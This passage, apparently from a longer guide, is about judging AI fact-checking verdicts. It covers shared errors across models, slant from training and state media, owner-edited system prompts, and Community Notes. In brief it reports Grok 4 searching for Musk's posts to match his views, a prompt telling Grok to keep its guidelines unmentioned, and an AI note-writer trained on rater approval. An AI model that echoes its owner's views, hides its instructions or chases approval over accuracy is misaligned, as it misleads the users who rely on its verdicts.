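AI companies train their models on much of the same web text, so a mistake that is common online can end up in all of the models. They also train models on text written by other models, sometimes deliberately and sometimes because the web now contains so much of it. A model trained this way can inherit errors much as the guru's followers do. A layperson may not be able to tell from the companies' names that two models are connected. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although they knew of no public information directly linking the two.

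Web search creates another connection, because two chatbots may find the same pages. If both rely on one source, their agreement is worth about as much as that source, which may be plenty for a good fact-check but is very little for a propaganda site. Several chatbots repeated the story of the Danish pilot supposedly killed in Ukraine, so a user who asked all of them would have heard the same rumour several times.

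### Choosing a second opinion

These are the main options, from the least independent to the most:

1. The same model again. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed tests in which people put each hard science question to a model 50 times. With GPT-4.1, an older model, at least 40 of the 50 answers matched in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those.
2. Another version from the same maker. It probably shares much of its training with the first. In Kohli's test, pairs from the same maker had error correlations of about 0.44.
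3. Another company's model. This helps less than one might expect, since the average for pairs from different makers was still 0.39, and the three most similar pairs, including Claude and Gemini, all came from different companies.
4. A human fact-check that the AI did not draw on. If the AI cites the fact-check, the user has in effect already counted it. Otherwise its dates and sources may show whether the work was separate. Human fact-checkers can also telephone witnesses or compare a photograph with a map, as Alt News did with the graves in Minab.
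5. A primary document. For the peanut butter, this is the food-safety agency's recall notice. The AI's mistakes can't affect what the notice says, provided that the user reads it instead of asking the AI to summarise it. A missing notice is weaker evidence, because the agency may not have published it yet.

A second source needs to be accurate as well as independent. A stranger's guess may be completely independent of the AI and still be useless. Using one method of reading the models' judgments from their internal activity, Gorbett and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. In the two-source example, moving from the higher correlation to the lower one would raise the final probability only from about 88% to 89%. A second model from the same maker that was right 90% of the time, instead of 80%, would raise it to about 92%. A user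 choosing between two chatbots for a second opinion should therefore usually prefer the one with the better record on the subject, even if it comes from the same company as the chatbot already consulted.

Agreement is most informative between two reliable sources with different weaknesses. Barnett considers two students who are each right five times out of six. An answer from one student is 83% likely to be right, and an answer both reach independently is 96% likely to be right. If the students are weak on different topics, they will rarely make the same mistake, so their agreement can be even stronger evidence. A chatbot that is good with documents but poor with images might complement a human fact-checker who specialises in identifying where photographs were taken.

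### When the AIs disagree

If B copies half of A's verdicts, its agreement multiplies the odds that A is right by only 1.5, while its disagreement divides them by 4. Copying can produce agreement whether or not A is right, but when B contradicts A, the user knows that B didn't copy that verdict, so the disagreement counts in full. If the two sources are equally accurate, the disagreement cancels A's verdict and returns the user to even odds. If one has a better record on the subject, the user should still lean towards it, but less confidently than before.

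This reasoning applies to sources that usually agree. Two chatbots will agree on most claims, so a user should be surprised when they disagree. In Kohli's test, however, all nine models agreed on only 319 of the 1,000 questions. The majority answer was right on 72.0% of all questions, 90.9% of those where the models were unanimous, and 63.1% of the rest. Unanimity was therefore less common than disagreement in that test, and it changed the probability that the majority was right by more.

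Agreement between two models is not much reassurance. In the readings of internal activity, checking against a second model exposed only about 40% of the false statements that the more accurate model had accepted. Asking both models about the opposite claim can catch some of the errors they share by exposing contradictions. In the models' ordinary yes-or-no answers, this would have caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors on the three harder sets, after adjusting for the models' tendency to answer "yes". The remaining errors were harder to notice because at least one of the two models accepted the false statement and consistently rejected the true one.

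A disagreement is most useful as a reason to look for better evidence. Of the four chatbots that assessed the altered photograph from the White House dinner, two were right, one was wrong and one was undecided. A user who went with the majority would have been right, but only by luck. Looking for the original photograph would have been safer.

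## When the AI was trained toward one side

Two chatbots can also disagree because their makers trained them differently. If a Chinese chatbot and an American one disagree about Taiwan, a user may suspect that at least one of them would have given the same answer whatever the facts were.

Goldman argues that if a novice has excellent evidence that one of two experts is biased, no such evidence about the other, and no other reason to prefer either, the novice is justified in trusting the other more. His examples of experts with an interest include witnesses whom defence lawyers hire repeatedly for the same kind of lawsuit, since their reputation depends on testifying strongly in the current case.

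The rule helps less when every available source has some interest in the answer. Guerrero (2016), in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what to do if all the experts may be biased or we can't tell which ones are, and suspects this is our usual situation. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, adds that experts are prone to much the same cognitive biases as novices.

Goldman worries more about a bias that a whole field shares, because novices can hardly detect it. A field that excludes certain viewpoints may never collect some of the relevant evidence, and a field that competes for funding may habitually exaggerate its findings to outsiders. Asking more experts in the field doesn't help, since they have the bias too. The people who complain about the bias may be competing for the same money. AI companies could share such biases, for example about whether AI is bad for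 its users.

### How a model comes to lean

A company shapes a model's answers at several stages, and a lean can enter at any of them:

1. Training text. If most of what a model learned from on some subject takes one side, its answers will tend to do the same.
2. Human ratings. If most of the people who rate a model's answers share a political outlook, training on their ratings can pass it on.
3. Written rules. OpenAI's published rules for its models recommend "emphasizing positions with the strongest scientific support", as NPR reports. Somebody still has to decide which positions those are.
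4. The owner's instructions. A company can add a hidden text, called a system prompt, to every conversation. Changing it can change the answers at once, without any new training.
5. State censorship. A government can make companies block certain subjects. It can also remove criticism from the web before anyone collects the text for training.

Outsiders usually can't tell which of these caused a particular answer, and asking the model doesn't settle it. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, found in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* that models cited rules against criticising named leaders, then criticised other named leaders without mentioning any such rule.

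### What a trained verdict is worth

Suppose the maker of a headset trains a chatbot to answer "false" whenever someone asks if the headset causes headaches. Because the chatbot gives that answer whether or not the headset is harmless, its hit rate and false-alarm rate on this question are both 100%. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the verdict is no evidence. Learning about the training returns the user to whatever they had reason to believe before asking, but it doesn't show that the headset causes headaches.

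Most leans are less complete than this. Take an AI with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, which gives a "false" verdict a likelihood ratio of 9. Suppose training makes it answer "false" to half the claims on some subject, chosen without regard to whether they are true, and doesn't change how it judges the rest. The AI will then call 95% of the false claims "false" (50% because of the training and 45% by judging them correctly), along with 55% of the true claims. The likelihood ratio falls to 95/55, or about 1.7.

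As with an AI that tends to agree with its users, a verdict against the lean keeps its full value. The AI calls 45% of true claims "true" and 5% of false ones, so the ratio in favour of the claim is still 9. For someone who starts at 50%, the results are:

| Share of answers fixed at "false" | Likelihood ratio of "false" | Chance the claim is false after "false" | Chance the claim is true after "true" |
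|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 90% | 90% |
| One in ten | 4.8 | 83% | 90% |
| Half | 1.7 | 63% | 90% |
| Nine in ten | 1.1 | 52% | 90% |
| All | 1 | 50% | cannot happen |

Fixing even one answer in ten nearly halves the ratio, because it almost doubles the false alarms. The table also applies to a user who doesn't know whether the company interfered. If they think there is a 50% chance that training fixed the answer to their question, the row for half applies.

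People already reason this way about human sources. A drug company's study is more persuasive when it finds that the company's drug doesn't work than when it finds that it does. Sandman (2017), who advises organisations on communicating risk, recommends that anyone trying to convince sceptics look for an expert who leans the other way. But the user has to know which way the source leans. An AI that tends to agree with its users may answer "true" for that reason, and then its verdict is weaker evidence than the table suggests.

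### When the trainers followed the experts

The argument seems to prove too much. A company may well train its model to reject the claim that the Earth is flat, and we don't think that makes its answer worthless.

The difference is that the company presumably chose "false" because scientists agree that the Earth is round. If the evidence had pointed the other way, the scientists would probably have concluded something else and the company would have trained the model differently. The headset maker would have chosen "false" whatever the evidence showed. So a fixed verdict can be evidence, but that evidence comes from the experts the trainers followed, and a user who accepts the verdict is deferring to those experts.

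Suppose the expert consensus on some type of question is right 95% of the time, whichever side it takes. A model that repeats the consensus has a likelihood ratio of 95/5, or 19. Now suppose the user thinks the company is as likely to have picked a side for its own reasons as to have followed the experts, and that those reasons could have led to either answer with equal probability, whatever the truth was. The user should then expect the model to call 72.5% of false claims "false" and 27.5% of true ones "false", which lowers the ratio to about 2.6. The user therefore has reason to look for evidence that the company followed the experts.

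Like the followers of Goldman's guru, the model adds nothing for a user who already knows what the experts think. If the experts change their minds, a verdict fixed by training will also be out of date until somebody retrains the model.

### State media, censorship and language

Much of the evidence on national slant concerns China. NewsGuard reports that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false pro-China claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western chatbots (Lin and Blachez, 2026, *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail*). Mediaweek's *Study* (2026) adds that the Chinese chatbots declined to answer 24% of the time and the Western ones 0.5%. Refusals therefore account for about four-fifths of the gap in failure rates.

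A wrong verdict misleads users in a way that a refusal does not. Of the questions they answered, the Chinese chatbots got about 38% wrong and the Western ones about 24%. Some of the wrong answers were confident. DeepSeek, for example, confirmed the claim, which NewsGuard rates false, that China had blockaded four major Taiwanese ports during military exercises in December 2025.

Like the NPR test, this audit used only false claims, and all ten favoured China. It is therefore good evidence of a weakness in the Chinese chatbots, but it couldn't have detected a Western bias against China. Detecting that would require true claims that favour China and false claims that make it look bad.

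American models can absorb a government's view even if that government puts no pressure on the companies that make them. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched a public collection of Chinese web text of the kind companies use for training. They found 3.1 million documents that shared long passages with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. These made up 1.6% of the collection, but up to 24% of the documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would have left most of them in the collection.

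To test the effect of such text, the researchers gave extra training to Llama 2, an open model from Meta. After training on 6,400 scripted news articles, when asked in Chinese, it answered more favourably about China's government than the original model almost 80% of the time. The original model answered that China is an autocracy, as did a version given extra training on ordinary Chinese web text. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China is a democracy.

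The same pattern appears in commercial models, whose training nobody outside the companies can examine. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to questions about Chinese politics asked in Chinese and in English, without knowing which was which. They picked the answer to the Chinese question as more favourable to the government 75% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions about other subjects. In 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their main language, models' answers were more favourable to the government in the local language than in English where the press was less free. Where the press was freest, there was little difference between the two languages.

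The study measured how favourable the answers were, not whether they were true, and English text could have its own bias. The comparison between countries shows only a correlation. The models it tested are old, but Messing (2026), one of the study's researchers, repeated the main tests on current models. All of them still gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

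NewsGuard found a similar difference for false claims. In Lin and Blachez's *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (2026), eleven chatbots repeated false pro-China claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. Asked in English about a petition by millions of Taiwanese to impeach their president, Mistral's chatbot said there was no credible evidence of one. In Mandarin, it said the petition existed and cited China's state news agency. Three of the chatbots, including ChatGPT, did worse in English. Each chatbot answered only 20 of these questions per language, so Meta AI's rise from 10% to 25% is three more wrong answers.

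A bilingual user can check for a lean by asking the same question in both languages. If the answers differ, at least one depends on something other than the facts. Matching answers don't rule out a lean, because it may be the same in both languages. Messing compared nine current models and found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both English and Chinese.

A model's nationality alone isn't enough to predict its answers. *Do language models favor their home countries?* compared four models' ratings of six world leaders. DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping higher than the American and French models did, but it rated France's president, Emmanuel Macron, higher than Xi. The French model didn't rate Macron higher than the others did. These ratings matter for fact-checking because GPT and DeepSeek were more likely to agree with flattering falsehoods about leaders they rated more favourably.

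### Grok's instructions and political slant

Grok is the best-documented case of an owner changing a chatbot's politics. Musk had complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media". In July 2025, xAI instructed it to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated, according to Business Today's *Elon Musk's Grok gets updated to become a politically incorrect chatbot* (2025).

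The New York Times put the same 41 political questions to different versions of Grok. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, one answer after Grok's instructions changed was that the left had been associated with more violent incidents since 2016. This is a factual question, and the record of political violence can't have changed much in a few days. When an answer changes with the instructions while the facts stay the same, the user has direct evidence that it doesn't depend on the facts alone. That doesn't show which version was right, since the answer also depends on what counts as an incident.

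According to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), by 11 July more than half the answers had moved to the right, especially on the economy and government, but about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. Someone who knew only the instructions would have predicted many of these answers wrongly.

Later versions of Grok differed again. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared Grok 3 in February 2026 with Grok 4.3 in July. Grok 3 took a position on abortion in at most 8% of its answers, both when first asked and after some pressure. Grok 4.3 was more willing to answer conservatives. The study can't show whether xAI intended this.

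It also found that a user's views on abortion affected Grok's answer to a later question about gun control, but did not affect the answers of any other system tested. Two users on opposite sides could each get an answer that suits them and conclude that Grok is fair. A test of slant would miss this if it never told the chatbot anything about the user.

True statements can also be slanted. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) compares Wikipedia with Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model. Both report that Ohio's Republican governor, Mike DeWine, signed a law in 2019 banning abortion once a heartbeat is detectable, but Grokipedia first calls him "a longstanding pro-life advocate". A program that classifies political text estimated the chance that the writer supports conservatives at nearly 100% for Grokipedia's sentence and nearly zero for Wikipedia's. A fact-checker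 would have to rate both sentences true. The program's near-certainty about one sentence seems excessive, but the example shows why accuracy scores can't measure slant.

A company that measures the slant of its own model has an interest in the result, and so do its competitors. Whoever measures slant also has to decide what a neutral answer would be. A published figure is more useful if the company releases the questions and the scoring method, so that people with different politics can repeat the test.

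### Settled facts, open disputes and values

Whether a one-sided verdict is a fault depends on the kind of claim. Suppose a city capped rents two years ago, and a post says, "The rent cap was a disaster." The post could mean any of these:

1. The number of homes for rent fell by 8% after the cap. The city's records settle this.
2. The cap caused the fall. Economists who study the city may disagree, because interest rates rose in the same year.
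3. The fall was too high a price for lower rents. This depends on how much weight someone gives to tenants who stayed and to people who couldn't find a home.

The AI should take a side on the first claim, and giving both sides equal space would be misleading. The right verdict on the second is "undecided", perhaps with a note on what most of the economists think. If the AI calls the second claim "true" or "false", the user should adjust their belief only as far as the balance of expert opinion justifies.

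On the third, the AI can explain what is at stake, but rating it "false" would present a value judgment as a fact. Sandman holds that technical experts deserve no special credibility on questions of value, though they often claim it, and there seems to be little reason to give more to a chatbot that learned from their writing.

A user who gets a single verdict on a mixed claim like this should ask again about each part. The same method works on loaded political words. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that when ChatGPT was asked in English for the Nature study whether China is a democracy, it answered that China isn't generally considered one. In Chinese, it answered that this depends on the definition. "Democracy" has more than one definition, but a user can ask instead whether Chinese voters can remove the national leadership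 in an election, and the answer to that doesn't depend on the definition.

### What a debunker owes to claims that might be true

Some claims look settled as false and later turn out to be true. Philosophers have argued about this mostly when discussing conspiracy theories. Generalists think we may be suspicious of such theories as a class, while particularists think we have to judge each one on its evidence.

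Dentith (2021), in *Debunking conspiracy theories*, defends particularism and objects to the word "debunk" because it implies that a theory is false before anyone has investigated it. If people had accepted President Nixon's word that the Watergate allegations were just conspiracy theories, the conspiracy might never have come to light. Dentith therefore thinks that people should investigate these theories, and that we can dismiss one only if somebody has checked it.

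*When to Dismiss Conspiracy Theories Out of Hand* argues that laypeople may often reject a theory without examining it if it conflicts with testimony from a reliable source, even if they can't answer the arguments for it. Few people know enough physics to assess the theory that explosives brought down the World Trade Center, and nobody has time to investigate every theory. The paper adds that laypeople may reject a theory even if nobody has investigated it, because any evidence is compatible with endless theories and investigators can only pursue the plausible ones. A source could always be lying, but if that possibility were enough to reject testimony, we could never believe anyone.

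The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because one is mainly about how to investigate and the other about what laypeople may believe. Goldman's rule also helps with Watergate. Nixon had an obvious reason to lie, so his denial didn't justify dismissing the allegations. Historians and engineers with no stake in the outcome are much better sources.

An AI that debunks theories for millions of people is closer to an investigator than to a layperson, so more of Dentith's demands apply to it. It should be able to tell users which people investigated a claim and what they found. It should distinguish "investigators found evidence against this" from "nobody has found evidence for it". It also has to be able to conclude that a theory is true or undecided, which an AI instructed to argue against every theory can't do.

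Such an AI could still be right most of the time. In the experiments where AIs argued for or against conspiracy theories that participants had named, a separate check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true. An AI that called them all false would be right at least 91% of the time, but among 1,000 such theories it would argue against about 20 that were true. Its verdict would have a likelihood ratio of 1, so users would do just as well by remembering that most theories of this kind are false.

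### Four tests for a lean

A layperson can test an AI for political bias by switching the party in the question. Suppose a Red Party minister boasts that unemployment fell during her first year, and the AI calls this misleading because the fall began before she took office. The user can then ask about a Blue Party minister who made the same boast in the same circumstances. If the AI calls the second boast true, it has applied different standards to the two parties.

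The Oversight Board similarly asked ten models for flyers and poems criticising governments. On average, the models refused 14% of requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34% of those about countries that restrict it, although the requests were in English and came from an Australian internet address. Claude would write a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles but not against the king of Thailand.

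The result shows only that some models treat governments differently, since refusing to write a flyer isn't the same as giving a wrong verdict. With factual claims, reversing the parties can also suggest bias where there is none, because the facts about each party may differ. It is therefore better to compare the standards the AI applies than its verdicts. One pair is weak evidence, since chatbots vary from one answer to the next. If each difference were equally likely to favour either party, six pairs would all favour the same one about one time in 32. The test also misses biases unrelated to party, such as a tendency to believe whoever is in government.

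A user can also compare models whose makers have opposed interests. Suppose training has fixed half of one model's answers at "false" and half of the other's at "true", their other answers have the 90% and 10% rates, and their errors are independent. If both answer "false", the ratios of 1.7 and 9 multiply to about 15.5, which raises the probability that the claim is false from 50% to 94%. If they disagree, the probability stays at 50%. These two models would agree on slightly less than half of all claims, so the comparison is often inconclusive.

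In practice, models also share errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence. Companies from rival countries may have the same interest on some subjects, such as whether AI firms should pay for training data. And the Nature study suggests that when a user asks an American and a Chinese model the same question in Chinese, both may draw on the same state media they were trained on.

The user can also ask the AI for the strongest evidence against its verdict and who published it, then look up any report or dataset it names. An AI that can't name any for a disputed claim may be biased. But it can't cite evidence that censors removed from its training text, and there may be no contrary evidence to find. Nearly every false theory has a few odd facts in its favour, so the existence of contrary evidence doesn't show that the verdict was wrong.

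Finally, the user can read the maker's published rules. These may show that the company told its model to favour or distrust certain sources, and they can help show whether the company followed expert opinion. *Don't Change My View* (2025) reprints a Grok 4 system prompt in which Grok is instructed to take a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" on subjective political questions and not to mention its guidelines unless the user explicitly asks.

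Published rules may be incomplete. When xAI changed Grok's public instructions in July 2025, it was unclear whether the company had also made private changes. Published rules also can't include behavior that a model develops on its own. According to xAI, when Grok 4 was asked questions like "What do you think?", it inferred that it should match the views of Musk or the company, and searched for Musk's posts. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that xAI then added an instruction to rely on independent analysis.

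The law may eventually make disclosure more common. In July 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026) proposed that a company may be acting deceptively if it distorts a model's answers for ideological aims it doesn't disclose. Companies could avoid liability by disclosing those aims truthfully, prominently and persistently, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026). In *Chilling Political Dissent*, Calvert (2026) calls the FTC's premise speculative. The FTC also has political interests, since its proposal came from an order by President Trump and its example of a distortion is a company correcting for what the company sees as historical injustices.

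### Unwelcome verdicts

A model can be biased in many ways, so anyone who dislikes a verdict can easily find a reason to dismiss it. Partisans on X, for example, have accused Grok of bias when it contradicted them. But Goldman's rule requires excellent evidence of bias, and an unwelcome verdict is hardly any evidence of it.

A long run of verdicts against one side may be fair. Suppose Red politicians make 100 checkable claims, of which 30 are false, and Blue politicians make 100, of which 10 are false. An unbiased AI that calls 90% of false claims and 10% of true ones "false" will give that verdict to 34 of the Red claims and 18 of the Blue ones. Red gets nearly twice as many "false" verdicts, although the AI treats both sides alike and understates the difference between them. To show bias, Red supporters would need to show that the AI makes more mistakes against their side, which means checking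 individual verdicts.

It helps to decide how far to trust an AI on a subject before asking about a particular claim. Someone who accepts the verdicts they like and calls the rest biased will become more confident every time they ask, whether or not they are right. If they had first written down that a "false" would be weak evidence and a "true" strong evidence, they would have to discount a "false" even when it was the answer they wanted.

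## Whether laypeople can make these checks, and who could make them for the public

The advice so far is to test the AI on known answers, open its sources, compare it with other models and find out who made it. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that laypeople can use this kind of evidence well. He agrees with Goldman that the five kinds of evidence separate good experts from bad ones, but argues that using them takes expertise.

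Track records can be hard for a layperson to judge. A driver can tell that the new brake pads work, but not whether the mechanic was right that the old ones needed replacing. Agreement among experts is no easier to judge. Climate sceptics dismiss the scientific consensus as groupthink. To answer them, a layperson would have to know how much climate scientists should rely on one another's work. All scientists rely on colleagues, and the right amount differs between fields. When asked about their own funding, sceptics also point out that climate scientists depend on grants.

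Philosophers use the term "epistemic trespassing" for an expert judging a question in someone else's field, as when a specialist in the evolution of viruses decides whether lockdowns do more good than harm. Levy thinks such judgments are usually unreliable, and that a novice who decides which side is right in a dispute between experts is also trespassing, with even less knowledge.

Levy argues that people mostly use Goldman's criteria to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities will trust a professor, and someone who trusts a certain news channel will trust the doctor it interviews. Both are already checking credentials, so telling them to do so won't help the one who started with the wrong sources. Levy would rather make trustworthy sources easier to recognise. He compares this to the trade associations and other mechanisms that developed when towns grew too large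 for buyers to know sellers personally.

### Which checks on an AI need expertise

Levy's argument works best for long disputes with well-qualified people on both sides. He points out that where a track record is easy to read, people have usually read it already and the dispute is over. That is plausible for climate change, but much less so for a chatbot that a company updated last month or a rumour that appeared last night, because nobody has had time to make even the easy checks.

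The checks on an AI also differ in what they require:

| Check | What the user needs |
|---|---|
| Asking about the opposite claim in a new conversation | The ability to notice a contradiction |
| Testing the AI on known answers | Knowledge of one's own town or job |
| Finding a name or date on a cited page | A few minutes of reading |
| Judging whether the cited page is a good source | Knowledge of the subject, or trust in someone who has it |
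| Judging whether two AIs make the same mistakes | Somebody else's measurements |
| Judging whether a model's training followed the experts | The company's records, and knowledge of what the experts think |
| Deciding which side of a scientific dispute is right | Expertise |

Anyone can spot a contradiction in an AI's answers, whichever institutions they trust. But consistent answers don't show that an AI is reliable, so this check can only provide evidence against it. Testing the AI on questions the user can already answer may also provide evidence in its favour, and doesn't depend on trusting anybody else. The test covers only those questions, though, so someone who relies on the result for questions about vaccines is extending trust in just the way Levy describes.

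Levy uses ChatGPT as an example of a system whose record is easy to check. He says he can tell when it breaks down because it produces obvious nonsense or nothing at all. This is true of a crash, but a wrong verdict reads as smoothly as a right one, so the example supports Levy's pessimism more than it supports Goldman.

He goes too far in treating a novice's judgment as worthless because it is unreliable. If someone can pick the better of two sources 65% of the time, their choice is still weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. Their choice becomes worthless as evidence if their mistakes always favour what they already believed, which is a real danger when people judge sources on political subjects.

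### Deferring to recognised authorities

In an earlier book, *Bad Beliefs*, Levy held that it is rational to defer to the recognised authorities in one's community, even when they are wrong, as Simpson and Handfield (2025) explain in *Against Radical Epistemic Environmentalism*. He argues that humans gain their knowledge by copying practices they don't yet understand, and that people who tried to work everything out for themselves would lose most of that knowledge.

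This requires novices to recognise authorities, which Levy thinks is usually easy. Students, for example, can tell professors from security staff. But if two professors disagree, students can't tell which one understands the evidence better. Levy thinks they shouldn't try, and writes that "dogmatism remains a better strategy".

Simpson and Handfield reply with the case of a cult leader who predicts the end of the world. When the date passes, the leader uses difficult astronomy to explain why the world will end next year instead. A worried follower asks an outsider, who says the group is a cult. The follower can't check the astronomy, and the leader still has all the marks of authority, but the follower can see that someone who rewrites a prediction after it fails is probably not a real expert. People without expertise in a subject make judgments like this fairly often and get them right.

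They also argue that Levy's own programme needs people to make such judgments. For schools and newspapers to pass on reliable information, somebody has to decide which experts are credible, and not everyone who decides can be an expert. A community therefore does best when most people defer on most questions and some examine the authorities. This seems right, and it means that a layperson who defers to an AI needs somebody else to have examined it.

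On Levy's view, people have no reason to defer to a chatbot itself, because no institution accredits chatbots as experts. They could still defer to a recognised source that the chatbot leads them to.

Another risk is that each political camp will adopt its own chatbot as an authority. Renault and colleagues found that people asking Grok for fact-checks on X were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true of Perplexity. The two bots agreed on only 52.6% of the posts they both rated, and on 13.6% one answered "true" and the other "false". If it were rational to defer to whatever authority one's own side recognises, both groups would be rational in believing opposite things about the same post.

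### What an appraisal for the public would need

Goldman's list includes appraisals by people who are able to judge experts, and these people could make the checks for the public that a layperson can't make alone. Their standard should be higher than the standard for one person's private test, because if everyone asks the same chatbot, they may all believe the same mistake. A thousand doctors who are each wrong about 5% of questions will often be wrong about different ones, and their patients can get a second opinion.

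Good evidence for a whole public would include:

1. Repeated tests by independent auditors, on claims the company hasn't seen.
2. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate for each subject, ideally in each language.
3. The company's rules for the model and a dated log of changes, so that users can tell whether a record still applies to the product in front of them.
4. A way to report a wrong verdict, with a public count of reports and corrections.
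5. The auditors' funding, and their own views where these might affect the marking.

An individual couldn't collect the second kind of evidence. Measuring a false-alarm rate of about 5% to within two percentage points takes roughly 460 true claims on one subject, and measuring a hit rate of about 80% to within four points takes roughly 380 false ones. For ten subjects, that comes to 8,400 claims in every round. A funded organisation could manage this, especially if software submits the claims and people mark the answers.

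Full Fact's benchmark has some of these features, but nothing on this scale exists. Cameron Martel, who studies misinformation at Johns Hopkins University, argues that fact-checking systems should be transparent and continually audited, and sees "no corporate will" to invest in them, according to Glauser (2026), in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*

### Whether the layperson has to trust the auditor

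Levy objects that appraisals only shift the problem, since the novice now has to choose an auditor. Auditors may disagree, and appointing someone to audit them would raise the same problem again.

The regress can stop if ordinary people can check part of the auditor's work. Suppose the auditor publishes all 8,400 claims after each round, with the evidence for each answer. Readers could then check many of the answers. If 1% of the answers are wrong and 100 readers each check five at random, the chance that none of them picks a wrong answer is about 0.7%. So readers will probably find a mistake even if each checks only a few answers, provided they can recognise one.

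People who check nothing still have to trust those who do, but they can notice whether the auditor's opponents, who have good reason to look for mistakes, have found any. Having two auditors with opposite political leanings grade the same answers would also help, because bias could not easily explain their agreement. When only specialists understand the evidence for a claim, checking it still depends on trusting some institution, so an audit of such claims will give little to someone who trusts none.

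### How Community Notes uses disagreement

X's Community Notes already lets laypeople appraise fact-checks for everyone else. Contributors write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X's algorithm selects notes that people who usually disagree with each other rate as helpful (Li and Bakker, 2026, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*). A majority of helpful ratings therefore isn't enough for X to display a note.

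From past ratings, the algorithm estimates a viewpoint for each rater, which in practice matches left and right closely. It then treats each rating as a sum:

rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The last term accounts for support that a note gets from only one side. The note's helpfulness score is the part of its ratings that neither the raters' viewpoints nor their generosity explains, and a note must score at least about 0.4 to appear.

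Suppose 100 left-leaning people and 20 right-leaning people rate two notes. The first note gets helpful ratings from 95% of the left and 10% of the right, or 81% of all raters. The second gets them from 75% of each side. A simple vote would favour the first note. If the two sides count equally, which is roughly what the algorithm achieves, the first note scores about 53% and the second 75%.

This design is sensible by Goldman's test for agreement, under which a second opinion counts if the person giving it would probably have objected to a mistake. People on the other side are likely to object to a partisan mistake, but they may share mistakes that have nothing to do with politics. They also rate notes for helpfulness, which is not quite the same as truth. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) mentions a check in which medical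 professionals judged 97% of 205 notes about COVID-19 accurate.

Because a note needs broad agreement to appear, most never do. In the same paper's data, which now run to June 2026, 9.4% of notes had the status "helpful" and 87.1% were still waiting for more ratings.

X publishes the notes, ratings and scoring code, so outsiders can appraise the system. Wack and Warren read the code and confirmed that a note defending a post as accurate can never appear under that post, however good the note's ratings. Contributors had written 2,981 such notes on the posts in the study's sample, and raters marked them helpful more often than notes calling posts misleading.

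A missing note is therefore almost no evidence that a post is true. In the same sample, 7.0% of the posts that Grok judged false displayed a note, compared with 1.6% of those it judged true. If Grok's verdicts were all correct, a displayed note would have a likelihood ratio of about 4.4 and raise a reader's suspicion that a post is false from 50% to 81%. The absence of a note would lower it only to 49%. A displayed note doesn't always mean the main claim is false. Of the notes on posts that Grok judged true, 37.4% added context or corrected a detail without disputing the central claim.

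### AI-written notes in the field

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI systems that write notes, but human raters still decide which ones appear. Li and Bakker tested their own AI writer there from November 2025 to January 2026. It used Grok to search for evidence and GPT-5-mini to decide whether a note was needed and write it. Using 108,169 ratings, the researchers compared the 1,614 notes it published with 1,332 human notes on the same posts.

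Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all rated the AI's notes higher on average than human-written ones, although X labelled them as AI-written. The advantage was about 10 percentage points among centrists and smallest on the right. Yet 13.1% of the AI's notes reached "helpful" status, compared with 18.0% of the human ones. Timing probably explains part of this gap. AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually came later and got fewer ratings, which lowers a note's score.

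When the same people rated both the AI's note and the human one on a post, they rated them equally 71% of the time. They preferred the AI's note in 15.8% of cases and the human one in 13.2%, a small advantage for the AI.

When raters gave reasons, they were more likely to credit the AI's notes with good sources than human notes, and less likely to call them biased. But when they rated a note less than fully helpful, they called it incorrect about as often for the AI (24.0%) as for humans (22.6%). The AI's advantage seems to have come more from sourcing and tone than from accuracy. Its most distinctive fault was writing unnecessary notes, often because it had taken a joke literally. It had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, where chatbots have also made some of their worst errors.

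AI has since taken over much of the writing. Indicator found that eight AI contributors, whose operators it describes as anonymous, wrote 50.3% of the visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. The team that runs Community Notes reports that its own AI writer produced 52% of displayed notes in June 2026 (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*). The number of notes reaching "helpful" status each day, across all writers, had risen by 86% since the first AI writer joined.

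That writer uses two versions of Grok, one of them trained on what raters have found helpful. This training could lead it to write notes that raters like for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. Because the writer uses Grok, its notes also aren't an independent check on Grok. If Grok labels a post false and a note from this writer does too, the human ratings are the only separate evidence.

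### Whether AI is replacing human checkers

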